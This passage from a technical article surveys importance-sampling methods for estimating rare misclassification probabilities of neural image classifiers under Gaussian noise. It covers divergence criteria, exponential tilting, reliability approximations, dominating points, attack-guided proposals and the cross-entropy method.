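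The bound is on the absolute error, which makes it weak for rare failures. An error of 10% on p = 10⁻⁶ is an absolute error of 10⁻⁷, and the bound guarantees that only with 4 × 10¹⁴ draws, even if ρ = 1. The relative version is more useful. In the present notation, the squared relative error of p̂ is (E_g[W²] − 1)/n, where E_g[W²] is the average of W over failures from the optimal proposal. D averages log W over the same failures, so by Jensen's inequality

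E_g[W²] ≥ exp(D),

so the variance never asks for fewer draws than the divergence does, apart from the constant factor for the desired accuracy.

The variance criterion often requires many more samples than the divergence criterion. For a Gaussian proposal whose mean is off by a vector θ, the divergence D is ‖θ‖²/2 and the mean squared weight is exp(‖θ‖²), the square of exp(D). With the earlier error of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate, exp(D) is about 50 for MNIST, 5 million for CIFAR-10 and 10³²⁷ for ImageNet. Adding this error to the shifted proposal for the one-in-a-million event made it worse than crude Monte Carlo above about 1,200 coordinates when judged by variance, and above about 2,400 when judged by divergence.

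The two criteria differ because outcomes that almost never occur can dominate a variance. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but too strict to require, since it can be infinite even when the method's errors are small with overwhelming probability. He also proves lower bounds on the sample size, one based on the divergence and one on the mean squared weight. For two Gaussians of unit variance with means two standard deviations apart, these bounds are about 5 and 47 draws, respectively.

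Both bounds are correct because they concern different tasks. The larger one is for accurately estimating the average of every function with a finite mean square under the proposal, including the weight itself. Estimating a failure probability requires only the average of W, so the variance criterion can be stricter than necessary.

However, a finite divergence does not by itself make a proposal good. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the input is standard normal, the proposal is a normal distribution with the same mean but half the variance, and a failure is any value above a threshold. D is finite, although the variance of the estimate is infinite. At a threshold of 4.75, exp(D) is 1.4 × 10¹¹, about 150,000 times the value for crude Monte Carlo, because the proposal is narrower than the input model and so produces even fewer failures.

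### The exact condition

Chatterjee and Diaconis leave open what happens when n is within the range of fluctuation around exp(D). Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, settled this in November 2026. They consider a sequence of problems in which the dimension, the failure set, the proposal and the number of draws may all change, and call the estimate consistent if p̂/p converges to 1 in probability. They prove that this happens if and only if

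W(Y)/n → 0 in probability,

where Y is again a failure drawn from the optimal proposal.

If W is constant on a region of the failure set that contains a share q of the failure probability, the proposal gives that region probability q/W, so n draws place nq/W samples there on average. When W is larger than n, this average is less than one, and the samples will usually miss the region. The condition for consistency therefore means that regions where W is comparable to n or larger make up a vanishing share of p.

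This also shows why exp(D) draws are usually too few. If the error is again 0.1 per coordinate and every input counts as a failure, then p = 1 and the optimal proposal is the input model. Under the input model, log W is Gaussian with mean D and standard deviation 0.1√d. With n = exp(D), half of the probability lies where W exceeds n. To reduce that share to 1%, log n has to be 2.33 standard deviations above D.

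| Images | exp(D) | Draws at which W exceeds n for only 1% of the probability | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 34,000 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 million | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ |
| ImageNet | 10³²⁷ | 10³⁶⁶ | 10⁶⁵⁴ |

For CIFAR-10, the required number of samples is much closer to the mean squared weight than to exp(D). The divergence D is a reliable guide only when it is much larger than the fluctuation of log W. This holds for ImageNet, where D is 753 and the fluctuation is 39. With a divergence that large, this proposal is unworkable by any criterion.

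The condition cannot be checked from the sample, because it concerns failures that the sample may not contain. The share of draws that fail can be observed, however, and Beh and colleagues show that it is at least exp(−D). If only one draw in a million fails, then exp(D) is at least a million. But a proposal that produces many failures can still give an inconsistent estimate if it produces them in the wrong places.

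### Half-spaces: a small divergence at any dimension

Beh and colleagues work out how small D can be for standard Gaussian inputs and a failure set that is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance α from the centre. The Gaussian proposal with the smallest D has the same mean and covariance as the optimal proposal. It differs from the input model only along the direction u perpendicular to the boundary, so the other directions contribute nothing to D. Along u, the mean moves to a point just beyond the boundary and the variance shrinks to about 1/α².

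As α grows and p goes to zero, the divergence of this proposal tends to

½ log(2π/e) ≈ 0.42.

The limit does not depend on the dimension. Because D stays bounded, the estimate is consistent as long as the number of draws n tends to infinity, however slowly. Crude Monte Carlo, by contrast, requires n to grow faster than 1/p.

The paper's closed-form formulas also give the divergence at finite thresholds and for a proposal that points in the wrong direction. In the table, the boundary is at 4.75 for the first probability and 6 for the second.

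| Proposal | exp(D) at p ≈ 10⁻⁶ | exp(D) at p ≈ 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Input model (crude Monte Carlo) | 980,000 | 10⁹ |
| Mean moved to the boundary, variance unchanged | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Best Gaussian | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best Gaussian, turned by 20 degrees | 99 | 2,500 |

Most of the gain comes from moving the mean. The divergence of the mean-shifted proposal grows only logarithmically in α as failures become rarer. Li and colleagues find the same slow growth for smooth curved boundaries with a single nearest failure point.

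The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the result. If the angle between the proposal's direction and u does not shrink to zero, D grows without bound as failures become rarer. In a high-dimensional input space, small errors in each coordinate can add up to a large angle. On ImageNet, an error of 0.1 in each coordinate at right angles to a shift of length 4.75 turns the shift by 83 degrees. In practice one has to estimate u, the mean and the variance from samples. These theorems treat the proposal as fixed, so they leave out the error this adds. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) derives bounds that include it.

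The theorem also covers only half-spaces. Beh and colleagues call it an open question whether the best Gaussian brings a comparable improvement for general failure sets. The failure set of an image classifier can have a curved boundary and several separate pieces, so a single Gaussian may fit it badly.

Even for the half-space, the Gaussian with the smallest divergence is so narrow along u that its tail is much lighter than that of the input model. At a threshold of 4.75, its variance in that direction is 0.036, and any value below 0.5 makes the variance of the estimate infinite. This Gaussian is therefore useless by the variance criterion, but it performs well by the exact condition. With a thousand draws, failures with W above 1,000 account for only about 0.2% of p, so a typical run loses very little.

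The light tail does slow later progress, because each further gain in accuracy depends on failures that the proposal produces extremely rarely. Beh and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that crude Monte Carlo may converge faster than the best Gaussian once there are enough draws for both to converge. This advantage may have little practical value. For the one-in-a-million event, a rough calculation from the tail of W suggests that crude Monte Carlo would not become as accurate before 10¹⁴ draws. But the conjecture means that a small D guarantees only a low threshold, and that a proposal with a heavier tail is a better choice for very high accuracy.

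### When high dimension requires exponentially many samples

Agapiou and colleagues call it vacuous to say that importance sampling suffers from the curse of dimensionality without saying what "dimension" means. The required sample size grows exponentially with the number of coordinates d if D grows in proportion to d, but not if D grows more slowly.

D grows in proportion to d when all coordinates play the same role. If both densities are products of d identical factors, D is d times its value for one coordinate, and ρ is its one-coordinate value raised to the power d. Agapiou and colleagues trace the problem to the limit of infinitely many coordinates, where averaging the coordinates of a single draw would reveal which of the two distributions it came from. The distributions then no longer overlap, so importance weights are undefined. They stress that the product form alone does not cause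 the problem, because in many applications the later coordinates matter less and less, and adding more of them then has only a mild effect on the number of samples needed.

If the mean of a Gaussian proposal is off by 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate, exp(D) grows exponentially with the dimension d. If the error in the j-th coordinate is instead 1/√j standard deviations, which is larger than 0.1 in each of the first 99 coordinates, then D is half the sum of 1/j. D therefore grows like ½ log d, and exp(D) grows only like √d, reaching about 520 at the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet image.

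Chatterjee and Diaconis work out a case with strongly dependent coordinates. The target is a uniformly random path from one corner of an n × n grid to the opposite corner, moving only up or right. Under the proposal, a fair coin toss decides each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. For large n, exp(D) is close to √(πn)/4, which is about 14 for a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, where each path has 2,000 steps.

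Importance sampling can also need many samples in one dimension. Agapiou and colleagues consider a one-dimensional target whose density is proportional to a fixed proposal density times exp(−h(x)/ε), where h has a single minimum. As ε shrinks, the target contracts towards that minimum and ρ grows like 1/√ε. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds a clear difference in how importance sampling behaves in such limits, depending on whether the sample size grows faster or more slowly than ρ.

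How many samples are needed also depends on how error is measured. In Bayesian inference, the target depends on observed data, and for fixed data the required number of samples can grow exponentially with dimension. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) gives conditions under which averaging the error over all possible data avoids this growth. This result does not help with a single image, because its failure set is fixed.

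On ImageNet, only a very small error per coordinate is tolerable, even with a flat boundary. Suppose a proposal has the correct shift of 4.75 for the one-in-a-million event, but also an error perpendicular to that shift, spread over all the coordinates. The proposal has a smaller divergence than crude Monte Carlo only if the error averages less than about 0.013 standard deviations per coordinate. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹ and a shift of 6, the limit is about 0.016.

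## The nearest failure point as a guide to the proposal

Optimisation can locate a proposal's centre much more precisely than an average over a few hundred samples. It searches for the nearest failure point, which is the most probable input in the failure set. Under standard Gaussian noise, this is the failing input closest to the clean image, and the network's gradients help to find it. The classical method centres the proposal there and leaves the covariance unchanged. If the failure boundary is flat, this gives the shifted proposal from the earlier examples, which needs 538 draws for a one-in-a-million event. A classifier's failure set may also be curved or consist of many pieces, and the method works much better for some of these shapes than for others.

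### Exponential tilting

Let x* be the nearest failure point and α its distance from the clean image, in units of the noise. Exponential tilting multiplies the input density f(x) by exp(θᵀx) and rescales the result so that it integrates to one. For a standard Gaussian this only moves the mean to θ. Setting θ = x* gives a Gaussian centred on the nearest failure point, with importance weight

w(x) = exp(α²/2 − x*ᵀx).

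If every failure lies on or beyond the plane through x* perpendicular to the line from the clean image to x*, then x*ᵀx ≥ α² for every failure x. No failing draw can then have a weight above exp(−α²/2), regardless of the number of coordinates. Convex failure sets always lie on or beyond this plane.

When some failures lie on the near side of the plane, their weights can be enormous. The formula that Bai and colleagues derive in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, used earlier in one dimension, gives the mean squared weight over failures for any failure set:

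E_g[1_A w²] = exp(α²) P(X − x* ∈ A),

where X is standard normal. The probability on the right is that of hitting the failure set with noise centred on −x*, the mirror image of the nearest failure point. The variance therefore depends on how close the failure set comes to −x*. Li and colleagues accordingly require x* to be the closest failure to −x* as well as to the centre. They warn that this is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that tilting can have a larger variance than crude Monte Carlo when it fails.

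### Why the covariance should stay as it is

Under Au and Beck's condition, the proposal's covariance must stay close to that of the input model, so it can shrink only slightly, even though a narrower proposal would waste fewer draws far from x*.

Suppose the proposal has a variance of 0.9 instead of 1 in every coordinate. Each coordinate that has no influence on failure then adds

½(1/0.9 − 1 + log 0.9) ≈ 0.0029

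to the divergence D. This error alone makes exp(D) about 10 for MNIST, 7,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10¹⁸⁸ for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the narrower proposal puts its draws in a thin shell of radius 368 instead of 388, so the two shells do not meet.

To keep this part of D below 1 on ImageNet, each variance must be within about 0.5% of its correct value. Estimating a variance that accurately would take about 75,000 sampled failures, so leaving the variances at 1 is safer. When the boundary is nearly flat, 1 is already correct in almost every direction.

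Au and Beck also concluded that proposals built from random preliminary samples generally do not work in high dimensions. A randomly drawn failure point lies beyond the boundary in one direction, but its components in all the other directions are ordinary noise, with a total length of about √d. Centring a proposal on that point shifts it by this noise, which is irrelevant to failure, and adds about d/2 to D. For MNIST, exp(D) is then around 10¹⁷⁰. Centring the proposal on the nearest failure point avoids this increase because that point has no such noise.

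### Failures that need many extreme coordinates at once

A convex failure set and a correct centre still don't guarantee a good estimate in high dimensions. Bai and colleagues studied a box-shaped failure set, where an input fails only if every coordinate exceeds its own threshold. For a fixed number of coordinates d, tilting to the corner of the box is asymptotically optimal, so the number of draws needed grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. But they proved that the squared relative error of one draw grows like γ^(d/2), where γ is a rarity parameter proportional to the squared distance to the corner. This growth is polynomial in γ, but its degree is very high when d is large.

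If all thresholds equal t, the squared relative error of one draw is

[exp(t²) Φ̄(2t) / Φ̄(t)²]^d − 1.

As t approaches zero, the expression in brackets approaches 2. The proposal then hardly differs from the input model, and each coordinate exceeds its threshold in only half of the draws, so all d coordinates exceed their thresholds in the same draw with probability 2⁻ᵈ. The next table keeps the failure probability at one in a million and spreads the requirement over more coordinates.

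| Coordinates that must exceed the threshold | Threshold | Draws for 10% error with tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 538 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 310,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 million |

With 20 coordinates, the nearest failure point is the clean image itself, and tilting has turned into crude Monte Carlo.

A classifier's failure set probably doesn't look like this box. A box that excludes the clean image in every coordinate has a probability below 2⁻ᵈ, or 10⁻²³⁶ for MNIST. A failure probability of one in a million is possible only if the box constrains at most 19 independent coordinates. An image classifier also fails when any wrong class scores higher than the right one, so its failure set is a union of regions, whereas a box is an intersection. Bai and colleagues present the box as a very simple first example and leave other shapes and more concrete applications to future work.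 The example does show that asymptotic optimality, the usual standard for such proposals, is a poor guide to how many samples are needed at a given dimension.

### Curved boundaries and reliability approximations

Engineers often use the nearest failure point without any sampling. The first-order reliability method, or FORM, replaces the true boundary by the plane through x* and estimates the failure probability as Φ̄(α), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α. The second-order reliability method, SORM, replaces the boundary by a quadratic surface. Let κᵢ be the curvature of the boundary in the i-th direction along the plane, positive if the boundary bends away from the clean image. The second-order estimate is then

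p ≈ exp(−α²/2) / (α√(2π)) × Πᵢ (1 + ακᵢ)^(−1/2).

For example, an image with 3,072 numbers might have its nearest failure, x*, at 4.75 standard deviations, with a boundary that curves away by 0.001 in each of the other 3,071 directions. This curvature is slight, equal to that of a sphere of radius 1,000. But typical noise has a length of 55, and at that distance from x* the boundary has receded by 0.0005 × 3,071, or about 1.5 standard deviations. Noise must then reach about 6.3 in the direction of x*, instead of 4.75, to cause a failure.

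| Boundary | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True probability | Draws for 10% error with tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends away from the image | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,000 |
| Flat | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 538 |
| Bends towards the image | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,200 |

The first-order estimate is 6,000 times too high when the boundary bends away from the image, and about 650 times too low when it bends towards it. The underestimate is the dangerous error. On ImageNet, the same curvature would move the boundary by 75 standard deviations at the distance of typical noise. Noise would then cause a failure almost always or almost never, depending on the direction of the bend, even though the nearest failure would still be 4.75 standard deviations away.

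The second-order estimate is much better, but still wrong by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, point out that the classical theory guarantees its accuracy only as failures become rarer in a fixed dimension, which gives no meaningful guarantee in high dimensions. Their derivation shows that the formula omits a factor exp(−T²/2), where T is the height of a failure above the plane through x*. In a fixed dimension, T shrinks as failures become rarer, so the factor approaches 1. When the boundary in the example bends away, T is about 1.7 on average and the factor is about 0.2.

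Tilting remains efficient in both curved cases, even though its centre comes from the same point as the poor first-order estimate. Its draws have ordinary noise along the plane, so they reach the actual boundary, and the weights correct for the tilt. About 6% of the draws fail when the boundary bends away, and 3,000 draws replace the 6 × 10¹¹ that crude Monte Carlo would need. For boundaries that bend towards the image, Li and colleagues also require the curvature in any direction to stay below 1/(2α), which is about 0.1 at a distance α of 4.75.

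### Proposals that follow the boundary

Tilting wastes draws even when the boundary is flat. Half of the draws fall short of the boundary, and the rest spread over about one standard deviation beyond it, whereas draws from the optimal proposal lie within about 1/α of it. Li and colleagues show that the number of draws needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows in proportion to α.

Two groups removed this waste in late 2026 with nearly the same proposal. Wang and colleagues call theirs GeoIS. It first finds x* and the curvatures there. Each draw then takes three steps:

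- It picks a position along the plane from a Gaussian whose variance in the i-th direction is 1/(1 + ακᵢ), and computes the height of the quadratic boundary above that position.
- It draws an exponentially distributed distance with mean 1/α.
- With probability q it goes that far above the quadratic boundary, and otherwise that far below.

The draws below the quadratic surface are necessary because the true failure set may extend there. Without them, the estimate would omit those failures no matter how many draws one took. The final estimate is the second-order formula multiplied by an average correction factor from the samples, so the sampling corrects the formula's error.

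In the example where the boundary bends away from the image, the boundary is exactly quadratic, so all draws can go above it. About 9 draws then give a 10% error, compared with 3,000 for tilting. With q = 0.5, a cautious choice when the boundary is unknown, about 120 draws give the same error.

Li and colleagues tested their version on a random process with 4,000 Gaussian inputs and on probabilities down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. As the event became rarer, the relative error grew with tilting but fell with the new proposal. They also used a control variate, which is a second quantity estimated from the same draws and whose true mean is known. Here it is the estimated failure probability for the quadratic boundary. Because they could calculate the error in that estimate, they could use it to subtract much of the error in the estimate of p.

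Wang and colleagues compared GeoIS with tilting and with fitted Gaussian proposals on a paraboloid, an ellipsoid, a portfolio loss and a diffusion problem. In some cases its relative variance was several orders of magnitude smaller. They also proved an error bound that depends only mildly on the dimension, but it assumes that α² is at least twice the number of inputs. When the nearest failure is 4.75 standard deviations away, this allows at most 11 inputs. An image with 3,072 numbers would meet the condition only if its nearest failure were more than 78 standard deviations away, where the failure probability is below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. The curved example shows that the method can work far outside this range, but the theorem does not cover that example.

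Neither group tested an image classifier, where two difficulties are likely. The first is the size of the curvature matrix, which has about 9 million entries for CIFAR-10 and 23 billion for ImageNet. Li and colleagues keep only the largest curvatures, which suits physical models in which most of the others are negligible. In the example above, every curvature is tiny, yet dropping them all would change the second-order estimate by a factor of more than 1,000. The second difficulty is that many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at edges. Its second derivative at x* is normally zero, so the quadratic surface is a plane and misses all the bending at the edges.

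### Several failure regions

A failure set with separate pieces needs a proposal with several centres. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses dominating points as the centres. These are a minimal set of failures a₁, a₂, … such that every failure lies beyond the perpendicular plane through at least one of them, and each aᵢ is the closest failure beyond its own plane. The proposal is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point. A failure beyond the plane of aᵢ then has a weight of at most exp(−‖aᵢ‖²/2) divided by that point's share of the mixture, so no failure can have an extreme weight.

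The search for these points finds the closest failure, excludes everything beyond its plane, and repeats this with the remaining failures until none is left. For ReLU networks and random forests, each step is a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a network, the whole-number variables record which units are active. Solving such a program exactly proves that no closer failure exists, and a complete set of points would also yield a certified upper bound on p.

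Omitting a failure region usually gives an underestimate with a small estimated error, as in the Lorenz model. It can also make the true variance very large, because the rare draw that lands in the region has a huge weight. In 1997, Glasserman and Wang considered the probability that a sum of m random variables is either above 1.5m or below −1.5m, and tilted the proposal only towards the more likely upper tail. They showed that the mean squared weight over failures then tends to infinity as m grows, although the failure probability tends to zero.

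Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, repeated this example with 10,000 samples. The one-sided estimator performed about as well as one that covered both tails, because the lower tail held only 0.8% of the probability at m = 10 and a share of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at m = 100.

In their simplest theoretical example, scaled to the one-in-a-million event, a standard normal input fails above 4.75 or below −9.5, and the proposal has its mean at 4.75. The lower region contributes only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the failure probability p. A draw from the proposal lands there with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, but its weight would be so large that the relative variance of one draw is 6 × 10¹⁵. By variance, this proposal is billions of times worse than crude Monte Carlo, yet in practice 538 draws give a 10% error.

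The 2021 paper proves this observation formally. If the set of dominating points stays finite as the noise shrinks, tilting to the closest point, or to all points tied for closest, gives an estimate that converges to p in probability. The number of draws may grow, but not exponentially in the rarity, so that a draw in a neglected region remains unlikely.

But at a fixed noise level, many slightly more distant regions can outweigh the closest one. Suppose one flat boundary lies at 4.75 and a hundred others at 5.2, all in perpendicular directions. The hundred farther regions have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the closest. Tilting to the closest point sends only one draw in 100,000 into any of the hundred, so the estimate from a thousand draws would typically be about 10⁻⁶, with a small error bar, when the true value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the noise doubles all the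 distances and reduces the hundred regions' share of the failure probability to about 1%, consistent with the theorem, but someone testing a classifier needs the probability at the original noise level.

### A week of searching on a small network

Bai and colleagues tried the approach on MNIST in the same 2021 paper. Their classifier had two layers of 20 ReLUs each and an accuracy of about 95%. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2 to each of the 784 pixels of one correctly classified digit. They then used mixed integer programming to search for dominating points. Finding the first 100 took a week, and they stopped the search there. The full number of dominating points may be much larger.

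They estimated the failure probability with mixtures of 1 to 41 of these points, using 100,000 samples per estimate. The results with 1, 20 and 40 points were visually indistinguishable at every noise level, and they agreed with crude Monte Carlo with 10 million samples wherever it produced an estimate. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals, because it took samples away from the region that mattered most.

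A random-walk example with ten dominating points showed the same loss of precision. At the lowest noise level, using one point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ and using all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, but the interval was about twice as wide with ten. About 15% of the failure probability lay outside the closest point's half-space, but tilting to that point still reached most of it because the regions lay in similar directions.

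Bai and colleagues conclude that the most significant dominating points can be enough, and that requiring all of them is over-conservative. They recommend the traditional criteria when all the points can be found, and caution that their own approach risks underestimating the failure probability.

The MNIST result is encouraging but covers only one digit and a network with 40 hidden units. Ten million crude samples can estimate a probability with 10% error only if it is at least about 10⁻⁵. Below that, the evidence is mainly that the mixtures agree with one another, which is weak support because they all contain the same closest point and omit the same undiscovered ones. In the example above with a hundred regions, any mixtures that left out most of the regions would show similar agreement.

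### Finding the centre with an adversarial attack

Mixed integer programming is far too slow for large networks, but an adversarial attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error is an approximate search for the nearest failure point. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses such attacks to guide the proposal. Tit and Furon compared their method with the first- and second-order approximations and with the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal to samples. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle data of very high dimension such as ImageNet.

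Suppose the boundary is flat, the nearest failure lies at a distance of 4.75, and the attack returns a boundary point somewhat further away. The proposal's mean then has an unnecessary component along the boundary, which inflates the weights in the same way as the earlier errors at right angles to the shift.

| Distance of the attack's point, relative to the nearest failure | Draws for 10% error |
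|---|---|
| Equal | 538 |
| 10% further | 73,000 |
| 20% further | 13 million |
| 30% further | 3.7 billion |

Crude Monte Carlo needs 98 million draws, so by this measure tilting is useless if the attack overshoots by more than about 24%. Under the more lenient criterion based on D, the limit is 44%. Judged by the variance of each estimate, the tolerable overshoot is smaller for rarer failures, because the unnecessary component grows in proportion to α.

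None of the figures in the table depends on the number of pixels, so input size alone does not explain why the method fails on ImageNet. One possible cause is curvature, since its effect adds up over all directions along the boundary. Another is the number of separate failure regions, because a larger input space has room for many more of them at similar distances, and a single attack finds only one.

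## Learning the proposal from samples

An adversarial attack supplies a centre for the proposal but not the spread of failures around it. The cross-entropy method fits a Gaussian to sampled inputs, using the model's scores to learn both the centre and the covariance. It needs no gradients and no search for the nearest failure point. In high dimensions, fitting the proposal becomes the main difficulty, and most recent methods try to fit fewer parameters.

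### The cross-entropy method step by step

The best Gaussian proposal shares its mean and covariance with the optimal proposal. A few thousand sampled failures would give a rough estimate of both, but the input model hardly ever produces one. The cross-entropy method therefore works towards the failure set through a series of larger sets. It starts with the input model as its proposal, and each round has four steps:

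1. Draw n inputs from the current proposal g and compute their scores.
2. Keep the highest-scoring fraction, usually 5 to 10%. The lowest score among them is the threshold for this round, or zero if that score is positive.
3. Give each kept input its importance weight f(x)/g(x).
4. Compute the weighted mean and the weighted covariance of the kept inputs. The Gaussian with these parameters is the next proposal.

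Once the threshold reaches zero, a fresh sample from the last proposal gives the estimate of p.

For the one-in-a-million event with a flat boundary at 4.75, keeping 10% of a very large sample in each round gives thresholds of 1.28, 2.28, 3.03, 3.65, 4.19, 4.67 and finally 4.75. After these seven rounds, the proposal is the best Gaussian for this failure set, with a mean of 4.95 and a variance of 0.036 in the direction of the boundary. In one dimension, a thousand draws per round would come close to this result.

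### Why the refit fails in high dimensions

A Gaussian in d dimensions has d means and d(d+1)/2 distinct covariance entries. With n equally weighted failures, the error in the estimated mean adds about d/(2n) to D, and the error in a full covariance adds about d(d+1)/(4n). The table shows how many failures it takes to reduce each addition to 1.

| Images | Covariance entries | Failures needed for the mean | Failures needed for the full covariance |
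|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 308,000 | 392 | 154,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7 million | 1,536 | 2.4 million |
| ImageNet | 11.3 billion | 75,000 | 5.7 billion |

With d failures or fewer, the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least one direction, so it does not define a density. Larger samples still give a distorted estimate. If the first round keeps 1,000 draws with 100 coordinates each, the estimated variances range from about 0.47 to 1.73, although all but one of the true values are 1.

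From the second round on, unequal weights make the estimate worse. Let L be the largest weight among the n draws, divided by the probability of exceeding the current threshold. The draw x with this weight adds (L/n)(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ to the estimated covariance, where μ is the true mean. Since the squared length of x − μ is about d, this term adds a variance of about Ld/n in that direction, which is mostly noise. In *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025) prove that the covariance estimate is accurate if n/d grows faster than L, and that its relative error grows without bound if n/d grows more slowly.

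In the flat-boundary example with 100 coordinates and 10,000 draws per round, L is typically around 230 in the second round, even if the first refit was exact. A single draw then adds about 2.3 to a variance that should be 1.

L depends mainly on the proposal's smallest variance, λ. For a proposal centred on the clean image, the most extreme of n draws in the narrowest direction lies at about √(2λ log n), and its weight is roughly n^(1−λ). Requiring n/d to exceed this weight gives n > d^(1/λ). The paper proves that it is always enough for n to grow faster than d^(1/λ). This growth is also necessary if the narrow directions are unrelated to failure, and in some cases even if they are related. Ignoring constants, d^(1/λ) for CIFAR-10 is 7,500 when λ is 0.9, 9.4 million when λ is 0.5 and about 10³⁵ when λ is 0.1.

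The optimal proposal is very narrow in the direction of failure, so a better fit in one round makes the covariance harder to estimate in the next. Errors also compound, because underestimating the variance produces heavier weights in the following round. In the paper's test with a flat boundary, 100 coordinates and 10,000 draws per round, most runs of the ordinary cross-entropy method diverged after the third round.

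### A polynomial number of samples is enough

The number of samples needed for learning may still grow far more slowly than exponentially, as Beh and colleagues proved in the paper that formulates weight degeneracy through the ratio R. They distinguish the learning sample, used for each refit, from the final sample, used for the estimate. For each round, there is a finite exponent κ such that a learning sample growing faster than d^κ is enough. The resulting proposal then gives a consistent estimate without weight degeneracy, as long as the final sample size tends to infinity, however slowly.

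The theorem gives no value for κ, but the proof suggests 8 max(1, 1/λ − 1), where λ is the smallest variance among the proposals so far. For the flat boundary, λ is 0.17 after the first refit, which gives an exponent of 39, and by the last round the exponent exceeds 200. Beh and colleagues expect that their result can be improved, and the later paper's exponent of 1/λ is much smaller. Even so, polynomial growth doesn't guarantee a practical amount of computation here.

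The theorem assumes standard Gaussian inputs, which suits an image with Gaussian pixel noise. It also assumes that each round uses separate draws for the threshold and the refit, whereas practical versions use the same draws for both. More restrictively, it assumes that p stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. This excludes cases where failures become ever rarer, and it weakens the conclusion even for a fixed p, because crude Monte Carlo is then also consistent with any final sample size that tends to infinity, and it needs no learning sample. The theorem therefore shows that the cross-entropy method can remain consistent in high dimension, but not that it beats crude Monte Carlo.

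Beh and colleagues also show that the assumption matters, because if p tends to zero, the best Gaussian's divergence from either the input model or the optimal proposal is unbounded. The half-space result from November 2026 does cover this case, but for a fixed proposal rather than a learned one.

Their second theorem gives explicit rates. If one estimates the mean in all d coordinates but the variance in only r chosen directions, leaving it at 1 in the others, a learning sample that grows faster than rd is enough, compared with d² for the full covariance. The theorem requires exact, independent samples from the optimal proposal and directions chosen independently of those samples. Such samples are as hard to obtain as the failures themselves, and in practice the same samples usually determine the directions.

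### Estimating variances in only a few directions

The rate rd is useful only if the effective dimension is small, meaning that the optimal proposal differs appreciably from the input model in only a few directions. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2024), in *Optimal projection for parametric importance sampling in high dimensions*, worked out which directions to choose. They are eigenvectors of the optimal covariance, ranked by

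λ − log λ − 1,

where λ is the variance of failing inputs in that direction. The expression is zero when λ = 1 and rises steeply as λ approaches zero, so it favours directions in which failures are tightly concentrated.

They tested this on five problems with 100 coordinates, using 500 exact samples to learn the proposal and 2,000 samples for the final estimate. For a flat boundary with p = 1.35 × 10⁻³, fitting the full covariance raised D by about 7, and the estimates varied by 149% between runs. Fitting the variance in one estimated direction raised D by only 0.2 and reduced the variation to 9.4%. For a failure set bounded by a quadratic surface, the same change reduced the variation from 396% to 8.5%.

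These figures exclude the model runs needed to find the 500 exact failures. El Masri and colleagues obtained the failures by drawing from the input model and discarding safe inputs, which takes about 370,000 runs for the flat boundary. Crude Monte Carlo with the same runs would have a relative error of 4.5%, lower than that of the estimate those runs were used to improve. In a more realistic version, the failures came from a Markov chain of 2,500 steps. The variation was 18%, still less than half that of crude Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

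In their phase-transition paper, Beh and colleagues build projection into the cross-entropy method, so it needs no exact failures. One variant fits the variance only along the eigenvector with the smallest estimated variance, and another only along the current mean. They compared the variants on a flat boundary with 100 coordinates and on a quadratic surface and a portfolio loss with 334 coordinates each, with failure probabilities between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁶. In the standard method, the eigenvector variant either failed to converge or had errors close to 100%. An eigenvector computed from a noisy covariance tends to point in a direction where the estimated variance is too small by chance. Projection on the mean worked well on the flat boundary and the portfolio, but the quadratic surface remained difficult. The smallest variance was also larger in the better variant, as the theory predicts.

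### Using gradients to find the directions

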